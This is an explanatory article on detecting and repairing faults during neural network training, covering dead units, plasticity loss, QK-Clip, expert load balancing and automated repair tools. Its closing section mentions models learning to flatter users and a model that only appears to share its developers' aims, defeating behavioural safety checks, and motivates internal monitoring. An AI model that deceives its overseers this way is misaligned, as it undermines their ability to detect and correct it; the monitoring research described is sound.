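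Dohare and colleagues also tried ReDo on the robot, with 15 combinations of threshold and checking interval. Even with the best combination, performance declined over time and was worse than with weight decay alone. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and it covers only one task, but it shows that a repair method should beat weight decay before an engineer adopts it. On the sequence of ImageNet tasks, weight decay alone kept improving the network's learning for at least 5,000 tasks. On the robot, it prevented the collapse only when it was so strong that the agent got stuck with a mediocre way of walking.

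ReDo and continual backpropagation both erase whatever the chosen unit had learned. This is a particular drawback for stagnant units, whose weights are large compared with their updates, because other units may depend on their output. Liu and colleagues report that ReDo and similar treatments don't work on stagnant units. Their own method, KNIFE, replaces each one with three units:

- a frozen copy of the original
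- a new trainable unit with random weights
- a frozen copy of the new unit with its outgoing weights reversed in sign.

At first, the trainable unit and its reversed copy cancel out, so the later layers receive the same input as before. As the trainable unit learns, the two stop cancelling out completely, and the difference reaches the later layers. The trainable unit's outgoing weights aren't zero, so its incoming weights can learn from the first update. The method makes the network larger, but limits the growth by gradually shrinking the frozen units and then removing them. In the researchers' multi-player games, agents adapted better to new tasks with KNIFE than with earlier repair methods.

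### Preventing extreme firing rates

Robine and colleagues try to prevent units from failing. They add an adjustable offset to each unit's pre-activation. After every batch, they raise the offset by 0.001 if the unit's average firing rate is below the target range and lower it by 0.001 if the rate is above the range. These adjustments don't use gradient descent, so the method works even on a unit that receives no gradient.

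Suppose the dead unit from the earlier example, with a pre-activation of 0.5x − 2, receives values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1. After about 1,500 batches, the offset reaches 1.5 and the unit begins to respond to the largest inputs. After about 1,750, it fires on half of all inputs. The method never resets the unit's incoming weight to a random value, so the unit keeps whatever pattern it had learned to detect.

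In practice, the network's learned biases can counteract the offsets, so the researchers put a normalisation layer before each offset and use weight decay. The method adds two stored numbers per unit, or 0.07% of the parameter count in one classifier, and does not measurably increase training time.

They compared their method with ReDo and continual backpropagation on both image tests above, stopping the ImageNet sequence after 2,000 tasks. The table gives the percent accuracy near the end of training.

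| | ImageNet tasks, plain network | ImageNet tasks, normalisation and weight decay | Growing set of CIFAR-100 classes, normalisation and weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 79.0 | 88.8 | 74.4 |
| ReDo | 81.7 | 88.7 | 72.7 |
| Continual backpropagation | 88.8 | 89.3 | 76.7 |
| Firing rates held near 50% | not reported | 89.8 | 78.0 |
| New network for each task | not reported | not reported | 76.6 |

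Firing-rate control did best in both columns where it appears. On the ImageNet tasks, though, ordinary normalisation and weight decay had already raised accuracy by almost 10 points, and firing-rate control added an average of only 0.99 more. This extra gain is unlikely to be chance, because its standard error was 0.05 and every method was tested on the same ten task sequences. Still, normalisation and weight decay are clearly the better first step for an engineer with a plain network.

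ReDo's weak result on the plain network fits the earlier finding that ReDo left many units firing on 75 to 95% of inputs. The dormancy score can't flag these units because their activations are large.

The CIFAR-100 result is stranger because ReDo, which targets dormant units, left the network with more of them. With a dormancy threshold of 0.01, 62.3% of the units were dormant at the end of training with ReDo, compared with 50.0% with no repair. Poor tuning doesn't seem to fully explain this, because Robine and colleagues tried 15 combinations of settings. One was a threshold of zero with a check only every 100,000 updates, which would hardly change the network and should have done about as well as no repair.

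Batch normalisation may partly explain why the resets didn't help. Because it rescales each unit's pre-activation, a unit whose learned shift β is strongly negative stays dead whatever its new weights are, unless the reset changes β too. This doesn't explain why the number of dormant units rose. ReDo's success in Atari games therefore doesn't guarantee that it will work in a different kind of network, and engineers should count the dormant units again after a repair.

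It is less clear why firing-rate control works. On the CIFAR-100 test, keeping every unit's firing rate between 5% and 95% raised accuracy from 74.4% to 77.1%, most of the total gain. This supports the idea that dead and always-on units were limiting the network's accuracy. On the ImageNet tasks, the same loose limits made no difference, and accuracy improved only as the researchers narrowed the range.

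A 50% firing rate is also not always the best target. The most accurate network on the ImageNet tasks, at 91.2%, used a different kind of normalisation and no firing-rate control. Its units had firing rates spread across the whole range, and forcing them towards 50% reduced accuracy to 90.7%.

In reinforcement learning, agents with firing-rate control had the highest average score in four of six Atari games and tied for the highest in the other two. Some of the leads were small compared with the variation between runs. In Phoenix, for example, the average score was 7.4 with firing-rate control and 6.3 with normalisation alone, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.6 respectively.

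### Evidence from language models

Kaldi's routine is for speech recognition, and researchers tested the other repairs on image classifiers or on agents that play games or control robots. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used their rotation of eight languages and their separate Vietnamese test to study whether language models lose plasticity too. They trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. For each test, they measured the area under the Vietnamese loss curve, which is smaller when a model learns faster.

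The two smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle of languages. Larger models became faster at first, because what they had learned from the other languages helped, and slowed only later. The 83-million-parameter model began to get worse after its seventh cycle. The researchers reset the optimiser at the start of each language, so running averages left over from earlier languages can't explain the decline.

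They fitted a formula to the point at which the decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

P is the number of parameters and T is the number of training blocks, each of 5 billion tokens in one language. Doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models train on more tokens before declining, but fewer per parameter. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This roughly agrees with an earlier study the researchers cite, in which models of this size did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pre-trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. However, the prediction extrapolates to three times the size of the largest model they trained, and two of the smaller models fit the curve poorly.

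The effect was also small. The 53-million-parameter model's best result on the Vietnamese test was only 0.5% better than its result after the first cycle, and the researchers had to average neighbouring test results to see when each decline began.

The three smallest models also lost plasticity when the researchers trained them on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of language were not the whole cause. With the mixture, the 27-million-parameter model fell below its first Vietnamese result after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated.

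If dormant units were responsible for the slowdown in learning, their number should have grown as it worsened, but in the 12-million-parameter model their share stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning continued to deteriorate. That model also lost more plasticity than the 53- and 106-million-parameter models, where dormant units were concentrated in particular layers. Over 95% of the units in the eighth layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant, as did nearly 80% of those in the tenth layer of the 106-million-parameter model. An engineer who saw only the percentage for the whole network could easily miss this.

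Growing weights didn't explain the slowdown in learning any better. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank from the eighth cycle to the twentieth, although learning had already begun to slow. Faulty attention heads weren't consistently linked to the slowdown either.

The researchers suggest ReDo and continual backpropagation as possible remedies but did not test them. Resets may help less here than in game-playing agents. The models used GELU, a smooth activation function, so a unit with a small output may still receive gradients and recover without a reset. Dohare and colleagues also expect only a modest benefit when developers pre-train a model and then fine-tune it, because plasticity loss builds up over many changes of task. Stronger weight decay may be a simpler first experiment. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite work in which it improved plasticity, although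 the loss at the end of pre-training was higher.

### Dead units that need no repair

Sokar and colleagues found that removing dormant units during training did no harm, while resetting them improved the agents' scores. These results are compatible because a dormant unit doesn't damage the network but takes up space that a working unit could use. Whether to repair it therefore depends on whether the network needs the extra capacity.

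An idle unit can also be deleted, which reduces the computation needed to train and run the network. Demon Pruning, a method by Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, deliberately produces more dead units. It adds a penalty that pushes pre-activations towards zero and random noise to the weights of live units only, so the noise can kill a live unit but not revive a dead one. Every 1,000 updates, it removes the dead units. The penalty rises early in training and then fades, which gives the network time to recover some of the lost accuracy.

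In the experiment described earlier, the method removed 62% of the units and 80% of the weights of ResNet-50, which halved the computation needed to classify an image. The smaller network's accuracy was 71.5%, which was 3.5 points below that of the full network. The best competing method that removed whole units during training reached 68.7% at a similar size. When the researchers removed 90% of the weights, training took 61% of the usual time and accuracy fell to 66.3%.

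These figures support pruning when speed matters more than a few points of accuracy. They do not show that the removed units were useless, because the method had killed many units that might otherwise have contributed. Pruning is safer when the training method was not designed to make units die, as in the experiment by Sokar and colleagues.

Pruning is harder to justify if the network still has much to learn, because a deleted unit can't help with later tasks. An engineer who is unsure could make two copies of a checkpoint, prune the dead units in one and reset them in the other, and train both briefly on the kind of data that will come next. If the copy with the reset units learns no faster, the network probably doesn't need them.

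## Correcting attention heads and experts in large training runs

In large language models, the best-documented repairs during training apply to whole attention heads and experts rather than single units. Developers have mainly dealt with two faults: attention scores that grow without limit, and experts that receive far too much or too little of the data.

### Attention scores that grow without limit

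An attention head compares the current token with each earlier one. It uses one matrix of weights to turn the current token into a list of numbers called a query, q, and another to turn each earlier token into a key, k. The score for an earlier token is

score = q · k / √d

where d is the length of the lists. The head then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

share = e^score / sum of e^score over all the tokens

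A token whose score is 4 points higher than another's gets about 55 times as much attention. If scores reach the hundreds, the head will usually put almost all its attention on one token, and a small change in the weights can move that attention to a different token.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran into this problem when it adopted Muon, an optimiser that makes the update to a weight matrix equally strong in every direction. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a test model with 53 billion parameters in which the largest attention scores quickly passed 1,000. In the team's experience, scores that high usually cause spikes in the loss and occasionally make training diverge. The team saw the problem less often with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

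They hypothesize that Adam concentrates each update in a few directions, while Muon spreads it over all of them and is therefore more likely to reinforce directions in which the weights are already strong. Attention makes this worse because a score depends on the query weights multiplied by the key weights, so doubling both quadruples the score.

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, works on one head at a time:

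1. During the forward pass, the program records the head's largest score in the batch, S.
2. After the optimiser has updated the weights, the program compares S with a threshold τ.
3. If S is above τ, it multiplies the head's query weights and key weights by √(τ/S) each.

If the threshold is 100 and a head's largest score is 400, the ratio is 0.25, so the program multiplies the head's query and key weight matrices each by 0.5. The same inputs now give a score of 0.5 × 0.5 × 400 = 100, ignoring the small effect of the optimiser's own update. An earlier version scaled all heads by the same factor, which here would have cut a healthy head's largest score from 20 to 5. The researchers switched to a separate factor for each head because only a few heads had exploding scores.

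The correction changes how the head divides its attention between tokens. If the two highest scores were 400 and 396, they become 100 and 99, and the first token goes from getting 55 times as much attention as the second to less than 3 times as much. Such a large change is unlikely when the clip runs after every update from the start. If a head's highest score reaches 101, the clip reduces its weights by only 0.5%.

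Heads that share weights need a modified rule. In Kimi K2, all the heads in a layer share the part of the key that carries information about word order. The program does not change this part and instead multiplies the matching part of the query, in the head being corrected, by the full ratio (0.25 in the example). *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large model, adapts the method to groups of heads that share all their keys by applying less of the reduction to the key weights. The model's developers also changed the attention code to output each head's largest score directly, which adds almost no computation.

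### What happened in Kimi K2

Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with a QK-Clip threshold of 100. QK-Clip acted on about 500 of the roughly 3,900 attention heads (12.7%) at least once in the first 70,000 steps, and on none after that. The model's largest attention score rose quickly to 100, stayed there for roughly the first 30% of training and then fell. Moonshot reports that the loss never spiked during training, though the published curve leaves out the very beginning.

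This is a good record, but Moonshot didn't report a run of Kimi K2 without the clip, so nobody can tell how many spikes the clip prevented or whether the scores would have come down without it. Judging by the 53-billion-parameter model, the scores would probably have gone well above 100, but that model was much smaller.

Bai and colleagues compared training with and without the clip on a model with 3 billion parameters. They set the threshold at 30 to cause more clipping. The two loss curves were almost the same, and the clipped model did not do significantly worse on later tests. This is evidence that clipping does little harm, but the experiment can't show much benefit because the unclipped model also trained well.

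*Musec* (2026) proposes clipping the optimiser's momentum (its running average of past gradients) instead of the attention weights. At the highest learning rate tested, a small language model diverged with both plain Muon and Muon plus QK-Clip, but converged with momentum clipping. QK-Clip may therefore not prevent divergence when the learning rate is too high.

### Preventing the problem instead

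Another way to control the scores is to normalise the queries and keys, so that they have a fixed size however large the weights become. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that the largest scores stayed moderate in every layer of a 160-million-parameter model trained with Muon and normalised queries and keys.

Moonshot couldn't apply normalisation just before computing attention scores in Kimi K2, because the model's attention layers save memory by storing keys in a compressed form and never fully reconstruct them when the model is in use. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the attention layers in the Chinese company DeepSeek's next generation of models allow this normalisation, so the developers did not use QK-Clip. They trained the larger model, with 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. Per-head clipping therefore seems most useful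 where the architecture rules out normalisation.

More recent models also optimise heads separately. Ordinary Muon processes all the head weights in a layer as one matrix. Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 optimises each head independently, according to the Kimi launch announcement. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same change for query and key weights and reports better results than with ordinary Muon. This lets each head learn in its own way, but it doesn't detect or repair faults.

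### Experts that receive too much or too little data

An expert that the router never selects processes no tokens, so it receives no gradient, just like a dead unit. Experts that the router selects often train on more data and become more useful, so it sends them still more tokens.

*Switching Linear Attention* (2026) reports a small experiment with a language model that chose among experts inside its attention layers. When the researchers didn't balance the load across experts, nearly 40% of the experts on one side of the layer died, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 36.8. With balancing, perplexity was 16.8. A third version, which tended to keep the same expert from one token to the next, avoided the collapse without explicit balancing and reached 16.7.

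Developers used to add a penalty for uneven loads to the loss. A strong penalty can make the model worse, because training then gives up some accuracy for balance. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an alternative that gives each expert an adjustable bias. The router scores every expert for each token, adds the biases and selects the experts with the highest totals. After each training step, the program compares each expert's load with its fair share:

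- If the expert received too many tokens, its bias falls by a fixed amount u.
- If it received too few, its bias rises by u.

The bias affects only which experts are selected. Suppose two experts are candidates for the last place, with scores of 0.62 and 0.58 and biases of −0.05 and +0.05. The layer selects the second expert because its biased score is higher, 0.63 against 0.57, but weights its output using the original score of 0.58. Firing-rate control applies the same kind of rule to single units.

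DeepSeek reports that the loads stayed balanced throughout training and that the model performed better than models balanced only by a penalty. This comparison is between two balancing methods, so it doesn't show how DeepSeek-V3 would have performed with neither. DeepSeek also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

### How hard the bias has to work

Equal loads do not prove that the router is working properly, because the biases may be offsetting a large difference in the experts' scores. If one expert scores 0.1 higher than another on every token, their biases must move 0.1 apart before the two can receive equal loads. With u = 0.001, the value used for DeepSeek-V4, this takes 50 steps if one bias falls while the other rises. The gap between the largest and smallest bias in a layer is therefore a better measure of the router than the loads are.

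Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, measured this gap in small language models while changing only the optimiser. In the first expert layer, the gap averaged 0.084 with AdamW and 0.194 with Muon. The bias took hundreds of steps to catch up, and until then the busiest expert received four to seven times its fair share.

With Muon, the inputs to the first router all pointed partly in the same direction, which biased the router towards the same experts for every token. Off-centre inputs had caused a similar problem in Norton's game-playing networks, where they killed units. Hernanz used a similar remedy, subtracting the average input from each input over the first 3,000 steps, and the overload on those experts disappeared. The loss changed by less than 0.003, so the overload did little measurable harm in that period.

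These models had 55 million and 108 million active parameters (those used for any one token), about 50 to 2,000 times fewer than the large models that prompted the study. But Hernanz also collected reports from developers of large models, and several had trouble despite using a bias, a penalty or both.

| Model | How the developers balance experts | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Bias and penalty | The busiest expert in the first expert layer reached about 12 times its fair share |
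| MiMo-V2.6 | Bias | They froze the router during reinforcement learning after one expert reached 16 times its fair share |
| Motif 3 | Stronger penalty in the earliest expert layers | Routing still collapsed occasionally |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Penalty | Muon made the router unstable early on, so they trained it with AdamW |
| Trinity Large | Smoothed bias updates and a penalty within each text | Experts had collapsed in early runs, before they made six changes at once |

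In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in a typical layer received only about 1.2 times an equal share of tokens. The model's developers found the imbalance while investigating a later divergence and linked it to unstable training, but that doesn't establish that it was the cause. The Trinity Large team didn't test its six changes one by one. Doing so may not have been worth the delay, since the team needed a working model quickly, but other engineers can't tell which changes to copy.

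### Replacing the fixed step

In Kimi K3, which has 896 experts per layer and uses 16 for each token, Moonshot replaced the fixed step used to adjust the experts' biases (*Kimi K3*, 2026). Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that a small step adapts slowly, while a large one makes the loads swing back and forth. Its replacement, Quantile Balancing, calculates the bias that would give each expert its target load.

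Suppose an expert should receive two of eight tokens but currently receives none. For each token, the program calculates how far the expert's score falls short of the level needed for selection. If the two smallest shortfalls are 0.02 and 0.05 and the next is 0.09, raising the expert's bias by 0.07 gives it exactly two tokens. With a fixed step of 0.001, the expert would need more than 50 updates to gain both tokens. Because all the experts' biases change together, the level needed for selection also moves, so the number of tokens each expert receives takes a few steps to settle.

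The program counts how many scores fall into each of a series of narrow ranges, so it doesn't have to sort the scores of millions of tokens. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2 needs about 2.5 times as much computation as Kimi K3 to reach the same loss. That figure covers many changes to the architecture, data and training, so it doesn't show how much Quantile Balancing contributed.

### Loss spikes despite balanced experts

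DeepSeek kept the bias for DeepSeek-V4, with a step of 0.001 and a weak penalty. In the first three expert layers, a fixed rule assigns each token to experts by the token's identity, so routing there can't come to favor particular experts during training. Training still produced loss spikes. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. Returning to an earlier checkpoint stopped the spikes only temporarily.

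The first of two remedies limited the numbers inside each expert throughout training. Each expert's activation function multiplies two components. One had to stay between −10 and 10, and the other couldn't exceed 10, so a positive product couldn't exceed about 100.

The second, Anticipatory Routing, processes each batch with the current weights but selects experts with weights from some steps earlier. This is meant to break a cycle in which extreme values disturb the routing, which then produces more extreme values. Anticipatory Routing makes training about 20% slower, so the program uses it only after detecting a loss spike. The program then goes back to a slightly earlier point in training, switches Anticipatory Routing on for a period and later returns to normal training.

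*DeepSeek-V4* reports that both remedies stabilised training without making the model worse, though why they work is not fully understood. As with Kimi K2, there is no matching full-size run without the remedies. But the spikes returned after simple rollbacks, which shows that the fault was persistent and not the result of an unlucky batch.

### Following single heads with the local learning coefficient

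Extreme scores and uneven loads are easy to measure, but they reveal little about what a head has learned. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex a part of the model is, by considering how many nearby settings of its weights work almost as well as the current one. If the loss may rise by at most a small amount ε, the volume of acceptable settings is roughly

volume ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. When ε is halved, the volume shrinks to a quarter if λ is 2, but to about a thousandth if λ is 10. A high coefficient therefore means that the weights have to be set precisely. Researchers estimate λ by letting the weights wander randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

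*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) measures the coefficient for one head at a time, keeping all other weights fixed. The heads of a small language model had similar coefficients early in training, which then diverged in different patterns for different types of head. By the end, heads with low coefficients followed simple rules, such as matching brackets or continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, while those with high coefficients had memorised many short combinations of words.

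A low coefficient therefore does not by itself show that a head is faulty. A head that later layers ignored completely would have a coefficient of zero, because changing its weights would not affect the loss, but a head with a simple and important job might also score low. Removing the head from a copy of the checkpoint would help distinguish the two cases.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a mathematical study of a simplified attention layer, finds that heads first learn the same easy pattern and only later learn different ones. An engineer who removes heads that seem redundant early in training could therefore delete some that were about to specialise.

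The coefficient also doesn't indicate how to change a head, whereas QK-Clip calculates the size of its correction directly from the largest score. Even a clearly abnormal head may not need correcting, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no consistent link between faulty heads and slower learning.

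## Software that checks a training run and repairs it automatically

QK-Clip and expert balancing each correct one fault that a development team already knew about. Several research tools cover more faults by checking a run's activations, weights and gradients against fixed rules, and one of them also changes the training program and tries again. These tools have been tested on small networks, and the results depend heavily on which faults the researchers chose.

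### Rules for recognising a fault

TFCheck, the tool by Ben Braiek and Khomh, stores the recent outputs of every unit and warns the developer if too many units in a layer are dead or saturated. It also compares the size of a layer's updates with the size of its parameters:

r = log₁₀(mean |update| / mean |parameter|)

The result, r, should lie between −4 and −1. If a layer's weights average 0.5 and change by 0.005 per step, r is −2, which is the recommended value. If they change by 0.2, r is about −0.4, and the learning rate is probably too high.

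TFCheck prints a warning or stops the run, and the developer has to fix the problem. It raised a relevant warning for all 15 programs that Ben Braiek and Khomh tested, including one in which they gave randomly chosen units huge negative biases. But all 15 programs were faulty, so the test doesn't measure how often TFCheck raises false alarms.

*DeepLocalize* (2021) describes a tool that also looks for where a fault arises but doesn't suggest a remedy. It works through the network layer by layer, checks the values before and after each activation function, then checks the loss and accuracy, and stops at the first error. According to *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024), it reports the type of fault, the layer, the iteration and whether the error arose in the forward or backward pass.

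*DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2022) added checks for faults that develop gradually, such as vanishing gradients, which shrink towards zero as they pass back through the layers. It also has 24 rules that match a symptom to one of seven suggested changes.

One example was a program from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It sorted inputs into two classes but applied softmax to a single output. Softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1, so a single output always becomes 1, whatever the input. DeepLocalize took about 2 seconds to report a numerical error in the gradients of layer 7. DeepDiagnosis took 35 seconds and also advised changing the activation function in layer 8, which was the actual mistake. AutoTrainer, which makes repairs itself, diagnosed dead units, tried several remedies and stopped after eight minutes without fixing the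 problem.

### One cycle of detection and repair

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *An Automated Monitoring and Repairing System for DNN Training*, tested AutoTrainer on a 34-layer classifier of handwritten digits. They trained the classifier 100 times. In 80 runs, so many ReLU units died that accuracy averaged 11%, about as good as guessing. The other 20 runs averaged 85%. The runs differed only in random details such as the starting weights, so a developer could not have told from the code which ones would fail.

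In a failing run, AutoTrainer goes through the following cycle:

1. It records the loss, the accuracy, the weights and outputs of each layer, and the gradient of each unit.
2. Every three iterations, it compares these records with its rules. It diagnoses dying ReLU units if at least 70% of the network's units have a gradient of zero and accuracy is still low.
3. It stops the run and applies the first remedy on its list for that problem, which is to replace the activation function.
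4. It trains the changed network and keeps checking. If the same symptom returns, it tries batch normalisation and then a different method of drawing the starting weights. If a new symptom appears, it treats that one next.
5. If training finishes without symptoms, it delivers the model. If it runs out of remedies, it gives the developer the full log.

The earlier example of a dead unit, with a pre-activation of 0.5x − 2, shows why the first two remedies can work. Leaky ReLU, one possible replacement for ReLU, multiplies negative numbers by a small factor, such as 0.01, instead of turning them into zero. Its slope for negative numbers is then 0.01, so the unit receives a small gradient and can learn again. Batch normalisation subtracts the unit's average pre-activation, so the unit immediately fires on about half of its inputs. After AutoTrainer's repair, the digit classifier reached 93% accuracy.

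Zhang and colleagues write that AutoTrainer restarts training in the fourth step, but Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2023) write in *Repairing DNN Architecture* that it continues from the weights it has already trained. The difference matters for the last remedy, because a new method of drawing starting weights has no effect unless training starts over.

The table lists the main tests for faults in units and gradients. AutoTrainer applies the changes in the last column, whereas DeepDiagnosis only recommends a change.

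| Symptom | Tool | Test | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead units | AutoTrainer | At least 70% of units have zero gradient, and accuracy is low | Activation function, batch normalisation, starting weights |
| Saturated units | DeepDiagnosis | More than half the units in a layer have pre-activations beyond 5 or −5 | Input data, starting weights, learning rate |
| Vanishing gradient | AutoTrainer | The gradient in an early layer is below 0.0001 and at most a thousandth of that in the last layer, and accuracy is low | Activation function, batch normalisation |
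| Exploding gradient | AutoTrainer | The gradient in an early layer is at least 70 times that in the last layer, or is no longer a valid number, and accuracy is low | Activation function, batch normalisation, a limit on gradients |
| Unchanged weights | DeepDiagnosis | Values stay the same for five steps | Learning rate, optimiser, starting weights, last layer's activation function or the loss function |

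### Remedies that change the whole run

None of these remedies targets a single unit. AutoTrainer has nine remedies, and the others adjust the learning rate, batch size, optimiser, loss function or input data. Even when the symptom appears in individual units, the remedy also affects the units that were working.

This is reasonable when 70% of a network's units are dead, because so many failures probably have a common cause. If the learning rate is far too high, resetting the dead units one by one would not fix the cause, and the new units would probably die too. The rule is less useful for milder faults. A network with 40% of its units dead passes AutoTrainer's test, although ReDo or continual backpropagation might recover some of the lost capacity.

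Fixed thresholds can also raise false alarms in sparse networks. DeepDiagnosis reports dead units when more than 70% of a layer's ReLU outputs are zero. The sparse language models that Cetin and colleagues trained would probably trigger this report, although they performed well. AutoTrainer avoids this particular mistake by also requiring low accuracy before it reports a problem.

Restarting training takes little computation only when the network is small. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, monitoring slowed a healthy run by about 1%, but a run that needed repair took 2.1 times as long on average, almost entirely because of retraining. Their networks had between 141 and 5.7 million parameters. Fully restarting a model the size of Kimi K2 could waste weeks of computation, which is a good reason to correct single attention heads or return to a recent checkpoint instead.

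### Why two evaluations disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoTrainer on 701 models trained on six datasets. Of these, 422 had a total of 506 problems. AutoTrainer detected every problem, raised no false alarms on the 279 healthy models and fixed 498 problems, or 98.42%. The average accuracy of the repaired models rose from 41.8% to 78.2%.

Kim and colleagues' comparison was much less favourable. They tested an earlier version, which covered five types of problem. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues had reported in *AUTOTRAINER* that this version fixed 309 of 316 problems. Kim and colleagues compared it with random search, which trains the network with randomly chosen settings and keeps the best result, and with two tuning methods, HEBO and BOHB, which use earlier results to choose the next settings.

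In the 52 combinations of fault and time limit where all four methods could run, HEBO significantly improved the model in 36, BOHB in 35, random search in 33 and AutoTrainer in 27. The researchers also measured how much of the lost performance each method recovered:

improvement rate = (repaired − faulty) / (correct − faulty)

If a fault lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% and a repair raises it to 71%, the improvement rate is 0.55. Random search and HEBO each had a median improvement rate of 0.55 when given 20 times the original training time. BOHB's median was 0.45 and AutoTrainer's was 0.18.

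The two evaluations used different faults. Many of the models in the AutoTrainer collection had collapsed to an accuracy of around 10%, and a collapse produces obvious symptoms. Kim and colleagues inserted faults into working programs and kept only those of medium severity, discarding any that cut accuracy to less than a tenth of its original level or made the model less than 15% worse. AutoTrainer found no symptom in one of the remaining programs, where a learning rate that was too low reduced a digit classifier's accuracy from 99% to 85%.

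AutoTrainer also had no remedy for some of the faults. One was a missing activation function in a news classifier, where AutoTrainer's changes reduced accuracy from 30% to 12%, while random search reached 68%. On a digit classifier with badly chosen starting weights, however, AutoTrainer raised accuracy from 11% to 99%, while random search reached only 43%.

The labels in the AutoTrainer collection also favoured the tool. If a model came without a problem description, Zhang and colleagues used AutoTrainer's own symptoms and thresholds to decide whether it had a problem. For those models, perfect detection mainly shows that the tool follows its own rules. Zhang and colleagues also counted a problem as fixed when its symptom stopped appearing, whereas Kim and colleagues required a significant gain on test data. Eleven of the 414 repaired models lost accuracy, including one that fell from 75%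 to 69%.

For problems that appeared in only some runs, AutoTrainer's repairs raised accuracy by an average of 8.5 points, compared with 2.7 points for training again without repairs.

A third set of tests suggests that a tool's results depend on which faults it is tested on. Wardat and colleagues, who developed DeepDiagnosis, collected 53 faulty programs, mostly from Stack Overflow and the code-sharing site GitHub. AutoTrainer identified 24 of them as faulty and repaired 16. DeepDiagnosis identified 46 of the 53, or 87%, but only 138 of 203 faulty models from the AutoTrainer collection, or 68%. Each tool did better on the faults its own developers had gathered.

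Random search is impractical for a large language model because it needs many complete training runs. Its successful repairs also changed 80 to 90% of the settings, so the developer still doesn't know what was wrong. Its strong results mainly show how little AutoTrainer gained from its diagnoses on these faults.

No method did well on the most complex program, an image classifier with 27 adjustable settings. Random search, HEBO and BOHB repaired none of its three faults when given 20 times the original training time. AutoTrainer raised accuracy from 61% to 72% for one fault and found no symptom in the other two.

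### Language models as fault finders

A language model can look for mistakes in the training program without running it. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the code of 22 faulty programs and usually told it the task and the dataset. They compared its answers with those of four tools, including DeepDiagnosis. Because a program can often be repaired in several ways, they also searched for and accepted alternative fixes.

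GPT-4 identified 91% of the faults on average. DeepFD, the next best tool, identified 61%. It trains the faulty network 20 times and uses a classifier to recognise the type of fault. DeepDiagnosis identified 20%, although it had recommended the right change for 28 of 53 programs in its developers' tests. GPT-4 took about 15 seconds per program, but fewer than half of the fault types it suggested were correct, so a developer would still have to test its suggestions.

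The researchers also asked three GPT models to choose better settings for 30 faulty programs, including the 22 above. The models significantly improved 28 of them. Given 20 times the original training time, HEBO and BOHB each improved 19, random search 17 and AutoTrainer 10. The GPT models also repaired all three faults in the image classifier that the tuning methods had failed to repair, bringing its accuracy to 68 or 69%, compared with 70% for the correct version.

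Diagnosis probably contributed little to these repairs. Seven different faults had lowered the news classifier's accuracy to between 28% and 67%, and the GPT models' settings raised it to 81% in each case. Kim and colleagues designed the repair prompt to work without information about the fault. When they included the faulty settings in the prompt in an early trial, the answers hardly changed. The models seem to have produced settings that generally suit the task, which is useful to a developer but doesn't identify what went wrong.

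Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data, since the nine real faults came from public Stack Overflow posts. The researchers point out that the artificial faults could not have been in that data, but several of the programs containing them used well-known public datasets, for which good settings are easy to find online. On the other hand, GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models would probably find more faults.

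A language model that reads only the code also can't detect whether a particular run has failed. Zhang and colleagues trained the same digit classifier repeatedly, and it failed in most runs but not all. A language model might flag 34 layers of ReLU units as risky, but someone would still have to measure the units during training to know which runs needed repair.

*SIGMA* (2025) describes language-model agents that use measurements from a training run to find faulty machines, not faulty artificial neurons. In a large run, healthy machines work in sync and produce similar measurements, so a machine that differs from the rest may be faulty. The agents gather evidence and check again if it is ambiguous, and the developers treat the final diagnosis as a "high-confidence, but still unverified, hypothesis". Other agents write and review new detection rules, which could make the system less dependent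 on a fixed list of symptoms.

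## Watching for unwanted behaviour while a model trains

A model can pass all of AutoTrainer's checks and still learn to flatter its users or give them dangerous advice, because the units behind such behaviour may have normal activations and gradients. Developers can test for this behaviour directly by putting questions to each checkpoint and grading the answers. This is slow, and it can miss behaviour that is rare or that nobody thought to test for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural safety measures may fail with a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. Researchers have therefore looked inside the network for warning signs that a program can read without waiting for the model to write anything.

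### What to watch

Monitoring the activation of a single neuron takes the least extra computation, because the network already computes it. An engineer who knew that a certain neuron fires on flattery could plot its average activation throughout training.

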